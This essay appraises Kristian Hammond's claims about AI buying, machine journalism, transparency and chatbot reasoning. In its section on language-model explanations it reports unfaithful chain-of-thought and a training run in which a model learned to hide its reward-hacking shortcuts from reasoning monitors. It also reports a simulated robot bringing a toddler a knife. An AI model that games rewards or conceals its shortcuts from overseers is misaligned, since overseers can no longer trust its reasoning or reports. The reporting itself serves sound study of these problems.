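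Whether a specialised system does better than a general one depends on the test and when it was run. In October 2026 four leading general models beat specialised systems at following instructions and spatial understanding in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum. But all four lost to a specialised model, Paimon, at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, as Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports. In one task a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly until somebody told it to hold the handles. A month later Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked newer general models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system with a dedicated design. The two rankings use different tests, so they do not show exactly when the general models caught up, but the tip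 was quickly becoming less reliable by the end of 2026.

Assuming that a model will behave well in one setting because it did in another is a related mistake, and now a more dangerous one for buyers. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first by presenting them as written hypotheticals and then by giving the models control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests. As robots they often misread their surroundings, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure isn't a normal error rate, but it shows why buyers should test a system where it will be used.

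Hammond's later checklist, *Best Practices for Bringing AI to the Enterprise*, starts with more durable criteria than breadth. He has managers ask whether the task is genuinely data-driven, whether they have the data for it, and whether they need the scale that automation provides. Managers can answer these questions before meeting a vendor, and the answers don't depend on how this year's models are built.

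### A buyer's guide from a seller

The booklet taught companies how to question AI vendors, but it was also published by one, Narrative Science, and promoted its product, Quill. *Narrative Science's AI Beliefs* (tra38, 2015), a blog post about the booklet from that August, highlights its concern about "black boxes", systems that give answers without reasons. tra38 counts Watson and deep learning among them. This test favored Quill, which had a "logic trace" that let people see why it had made its choices. Narrative Science recommended that other companies add one.

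Hammond addressed the problem in a later column on transparency. He knew that readers might attribute his views to his "substantial stake" in a company that sold explanations, but he wrote that "the causality is reversed" (Hammond (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*). By his account, the business existed because he and his colleagues believed that people who work with data and intelligent systems need transparency.

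This is believable, and it fits a career that began with programs meant to explain human thought. But it only answers a charge about his motives. A man who sincerely thinks explanation matters most will start a company that sells it and then write a guide telling buyers to look for it. His sincerity doesn't help a buyer decide whether accuracy, price or ease of installation should count for more than explanation. The companies that considered Watson might have welcomed more warning about installation.

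Narrative Science also failed some of its own tests. In its press release for the booklet, the company said that Quill produces "perfectly written narratives" at "unlimited scale" and that its "patented technology" does what data visualisations cannot. This is close to the kind of pitch Hammond wanted readers to resist. Reiter found similar claims on the company's website.

### His forecasts about machine journalism

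Hammond's most extravagant claims were about his own company's kind of product. In 2011 the journalist Steven Levy asked him what share of news stories computers would be writing in 15 years. Levy recounted in Wired in 2012 that Hammond tried to avoid the question, then answered "more than 90 percent". Hammond expected the amount of news to grow enormously as computers wrote up events that no reporter was covering, and did not mean that reporters would disappear.

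He was more careful about which stories would suit a computer. In an interview with Webb in *Transforming Data into Narrative Content*, he said the method works best for stories grounded in data, starting with sports, and that new kinds of data would open up new kinds of story. His view held up well. O'Reilly's *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves*, written from inside a rival firm, says customers met the idea of automated writing in 2011 with "quizzical looks and disbelief". That firm went on to automate earnings reports for the Associated Press and fantasy-football recaps for Yahoo.

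Reporters also used the software for more than producing cheap copy. Diakopoulos (2019) describes Klackspark, a Swedish football site that published automatic reports of lower-league games and alerted its staff when something unusual happened. When a girl scored ten goals in one match, a reporter called her, and the resulting article was among the site's most read that week. Diakopoulos adds that no jobs had been lost, "at least not yet".

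The 15 years are now up, and the 90% forecast looks badly wrong for what most people would call news. Researchers led by Jenna Russell at the University of Maryland used a detector to check about 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and classed roughly 9% as partly or wholly written by AI. The share may well have risen since then, but it would have had to rise tenfold to reach 90%. Hammond could rescue the forecast by counting every automatic recap of a fantasy-football league as a news story, since software can produce one for each player every week, but the forecast would then tell readers little about journalism.

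No program has won a Pulitzer Prize either, in the five years he gave it or in the ten since. Two of the prizes for 2024 did go to work that used AI. Reporters in Chicago used machine learning to sort through police misconduct files, and a team at The New York Times used it to find bomb craters in satellite images of Gaza. In both cases the software searched more material than people could have, and the journalists decided what the results meant and wrote the stories.

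## His criticism of opaque systems, AI strategies and chatbots, 2016 to 2025

Hammond's early columns mostly corrected what people believed about machines, but in April 2016 he argued that people were also wrong about themselves. The argument appeared in *Teaching Machines to Avoid Our Mistakes*, an essay for the technology site Recode, which is excerpted at length in McCormick School of Engineering's *Hammond Pens Op-ed on Intelligent Systems*. The year before, he had sat on a United Nations working group on autonomous weapons. The group discussed proportionality, or how many casualties are acceptable for a given military goal, and assumed that no machine should decide this. Hammond thought the reasons for keeping machines out were valid at the time, but he was surprised by the group's "unshakeable belief that people are actually good at such decisions."

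He thought people were bad at them, and cited research on the psychology of judgment. One example is anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the last one we saw. A father who has just read about a $1.4 billion takeover will think his son's request for more pocket money is small, but he won't after seeing the price of petrol. Another is the investor who keeps a bad stock because selling it would mean admitting a mistake. Software with the same figures doesn't have that reluctance, so it could ask, "If you didn't already own it, would you buy now?"

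That argument is sound for a program that calculates from prices, but much weaker for systems that learn from what people have written or decided. Hammond knew this. The American Genius' *What can we do about bias in AI?* summarises another article of his, on how machines pick up bias from skewed examples and from the people who use them.

Language models can reproduce a human inconsistency. In a 2019 experiment, people condemned someone for using group statistics to judge who was more likely to be a doctor, although people make the same kind of judgment themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two older models. On a scale from 1 to 7 for fairness, accuracy and intelligence, people gave that person an average of 2.28. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 1.81, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always gave 1. By 2025 Hammond had dropped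 the idea of an unbiased machine and told Morris that "it's impossible to build a system without bias."

Hammond ended the Recode essay by pointing out that military planners already use equations to assess proportionality, and said that the result "provides an anchor" for clearer thinking. This is odd, because a few paragraphs earlier he had described an anchor as a number that distorts our judgment without our noticing. A calculated estimate is certainly more relevant than the price of a takeover. But if it is wrong, a commander who starts from it will probably stay too close to it, unless he can see how the system arrived at it.

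### A rule against deploying what nobody can explain

Hammond took up that problem in *Artificial Intelligence*, his Computerworld column of January 2017. He wrote that academics, businesses and governments, which rarely agree, had all begun to demand transparency. Chief information officers were asking him how to use software that no one could understand, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had asked for proposals on AI that explains itself. He blamed the earlier neglect of transparency mostly on vendors, who had argued "that performance alone should support acceptance."

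His main rule was "do not deploy an intelligent system if you cannot explain its reasoning." Buyers did not have to understand the algorithm in detail. They did have to know what data the system needed, what decisions it would make and what reasoning it would use. He then described three levels of transparency, from best to barely acceptable. His example was software that looks for fraud:

| Level | What the system offers | In a fraud alert |
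|---|---|---|
| Explain and consider | Reasons, alternatives and a response to "What about X?" | It says why each feature suggests fraud, and the user can add a fact missing from the data |
| Articulate | The features that mattered and how they fit together | It points to the suspicious transactions |
| Audit | A record that specialists can inspect afterwards | The system's designers can trace what set off the alert |

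Hammond accepted systems that reach none of these levels only for tasks where nobody needs an explanation, such as tagging faces in Facebook photos. He would not let such a system judge mortgage applications because, even if it were accurate, it would not help explain a rejection to the applicant. How strictly his rule applies therefore depends on what is at stake.

The vendors had a better argument than he acknowledged. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how. If an opaque model wrongly refuses two good borrowers in a hundred and a transparent one wrongly refuses five, most borrowers would be better off with the opaque one.

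But accuracy is an average, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether the lender got her income wrong. Explanations can also expose a fault that an accuracy figure doesn't show. An analyst who saw the three clues behind the invoice alert in the earlier example would soon notice that they all meant the supplier was new.

### Explanations from language models

Chatbots seem to reach Hammond's highest level easily. A user can ask for reasons, object, or ask "What about X?" and get a fluent answer. Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, also write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers, who can read it for signs of trouble.

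The reasoning a model writes out may not match the process that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The likely cause was a bias towards "yes" that did not appear in either argument. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one commercial model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning, so this fault was already rare in the best models of early 2025.

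Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety card for the model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

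An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less, when it was cheating more. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which should keep that text more informative. But even at the start, the model left about one in nine of its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

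Hammond put auditing at the bottom of his scale because he expected any decent system to keep an accurate record of its steps, as Quill did. For language models the order is reversed, because it is easy to get a persuasive explanation from them but hard to get an accurate record, and this may become harder. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of steps, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

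Taken literally, Hammond's rule would now keep language models out of every important decision. Companies can act on the concern behind it by using the models where someone can check the result without trusting the model's explanation. For example, a programmer can test code, and a lawyer can look up a cited case. A lender has no comparable way to check whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

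### Companies that wanted an AI strategy

Hammond also worried that companies would be disappointed even by AI that worked. In a 2017 Computerworld column, *Why this company will help change the future of artificial intelligence*, he wrote that machines had learned to recognise things, such as a face or a fraudulent payment, but could not reason about what to do next. Companies kept asking him how to fit such systems into their business rules, and he feared they would become "disappointed and disenchanted" if nobody answered.

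Hammond put his hopes in Elemental Cognition, a start-up founded by David Ferrucci, who had led the work on Watson. He guessed that Ferrucci would combine machine learning with a system that could draw inferences from its results. Hammond thought the science already existed and only the engineering was missing. Like his account of why AI had come back, this view gave too little credit to new designs. Machines did become much better at reasoning, but mainly because developers trained large language models to reason.

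The fear of disappointment looks largely mistaken for the years since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

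Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

Some people did expect too much. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised the estimate to 75%.

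Todd's results are also consistent with Hammond's narrower worry about fitting AI into a business. Forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, which is still small. Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Even when a field progresses faster than almost anyone expects, a particular vendor can still sell a product that doesn't work.

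Hammond advised companies to start with the business problem. In his March 2017 Harvard Business Review article, *Please Don't Hire a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, he argued that a technical expert with a mandate to use AI would look for places to use it. According to a summary by the McCormick School of Engineering, *Hammond Writes Op-ed on Corporate Misfirings of A.I. Intelligence Teams & Strategy*, his reason was that innovation succeeds only when a company understands its actual problems and goals. He still believed in the technology, and called himself "a rabid true believer" in a passage quoted by Joseph Michelli, a business writer who agreed with him.

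He later joked in Kellogg Insight's *The Marketing Leader's Guide to Analytics and AI* that asking for an AI strategy is like asking "What should our shovel strategy be?" The answer depends on how many holes you need, how deep and how soon.

His 2018 checklist for O'Reilly turned this into questions for managers. The first is whether a task is really data-driven, which is harder to answer than it looks. In O'Reilly's *Bringing AI into the enterprise*, Hammond described companies where two or three experienced people make a decision by glancing at the figures and remembering one of 2,000 past cases, though everyone agrees that the decision rests on data. A system trained on the figures alone would lack most of what those people know. He recommended starting with work that nobody likes, such as searching through documents for a lawsuit, to free up the company's best people.

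Companies have mostly followed his advice about the title, though perhaps not because of him. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the CAIO* reports a 2024 poll of more than 1,800 executives by the research firm Gartner, in which 54% said their organisation had someone in charge of AI. But 88% of those leaders did not have the title of chief AI officer, so only about one organisation in 15 had an officer with that title. Gartner researchers quoted by SHRM, the human-resources association, also concluded that most enterprises don't need one.

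The best argument for a chief AI officer comes from Hammond's own column on transparency. Somebody has to stop a company from deploying a system it can't explain, and a sales manager who likes the results has little reason to do so. The American government gave the job partly that purpose. In March 2024 it told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers to oversee their use of AI and reduce the risks, according to *Do You Really Need a Chief AI Officer?* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Hammond's shovel comparison doesn't account for the harm a badly chosen AI system can do, such as refusing someone a mortgage.

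### "They aren't reasoning"

By autumn 2025, when Northwestern's magazine profiled him, Hammond was talking mainly about chatbots. He told Morris that they "aren't looking for the right answer; they are looking for the most likely answer." He said early chatbots might have given George Clooney's age as 36 because Clooney was most famous at that age. He also said, "They aren't reasoning. They just hold words together." The profile also describes AI as "sophisticated mimicry" and a "probabilistic engine", but those are Morris's words.

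Hammond tells a story about typing "solar eclipse March 2025" into an AI search engine before a trip to New Orleans. The answer was that the moon would cover 82% of the sun in the afternoon. He was thrilled until he realised that he would have heard about such an eclipse on the news. The engine had described the previous year's eclipse, which had received more coverage.

The story shows that these systems can be confidently wrong, but not that they can't reason. The engine used the wrong evidence, as Watson would if its documents repeated a popular error more often than the truth. Hammond also said that chatbots have trouble with recent events because they can't reason. A simpler explanation is that their training data stops at some date. Even a person who reasons well would make mistakes about recent events after a year without news.

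"Most likely" is accurate but incomplete, because reinforcement learning changes which answers are likely. If developers reward a model for correct solutions for long enough, its most likely answer to a math question may also be the right one.

The claim that language models "just hold words together" is harder to defend. Robert Wright, in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), explains that a language model develops a system for representing what words mean as it learns to predict the next word, though nobody gives it a dictionary. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people."

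The clearest evidence against Hammond comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054. Todd, who cites the survey, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at only 7%.

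Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. He adds that by October, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems.

A model can't solve an open problem by repeating the most common answer in its training data, because nobody has written a correct one. Hammond's own 2015 definition judges a program only by what it does, and we would certainly say that a person who solved such problems had reasoned. Someone who agrees with Searle could still deny that the model understands its solutions, but Hammond's claim is different.

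These results appeared roughly a year after the profile, so Hammond could not have known about them. But his claim was already doubtful in 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The same models can fail at things a child can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. For one question, a model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, basing each group on a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

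The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Small error rates add up quickly, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

This supports Hammond's advice to check what chatbots tell you more than it supports his explanation of their mistakes. Errors of visual perception, such as overlooking the steam above a mug, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less on visual perception than on text. Because the researchers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

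Hammond argued in 2016 that people aren't perfectly reliable either. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, once advertised that ordinary people beat every model. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out the claim that people are ahead.

### Losing the habit of thinking

Hammond's larger worry is that chatbots, whether or not they can reason, could weaken people's own reasoning. He told Morris that he desperately wants intelligent systems, but that "taking away our ability to reason and think" would be horrible for humanity. He supported this with his own experience, not with measurements of how people's thinking had changed.

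The worry may become more serious as the models improve. People learn to check a search engine that is wrong half the time, but if it is wrong only three times in a hundred, most will stop checking and believe the three wrong answers. Hammond realized the eclipse was false only because he stopped to think about what else would have been true if it were real.

Hammond wants developers to build systems that make their users think, for instance by presenting several views on a difficult question. He compared this to teaching, where his job is to help students learn to solve problems, not just to answer their questions. Such systems would be more useful to someone trying to understand a subject than to someone who only needs a train time, and companies may find that most customers prefer the quick answer.

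Hammond founded the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern in 2022, with a research institute from the safety organisation UL. By 2025 it was funding a dozen projects on how AI affects children and fields such as mental health, law, medicine and journalism. Some of its work supports the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures and the harm they do. "Before we can prevent harm or implement safety measures, we have to understand" the problems, Hammond said. In 2014 he had thought constraints on AI could wait until something like a complete AI was close, but the centre studies harm from much more ordinary systems that people already use.
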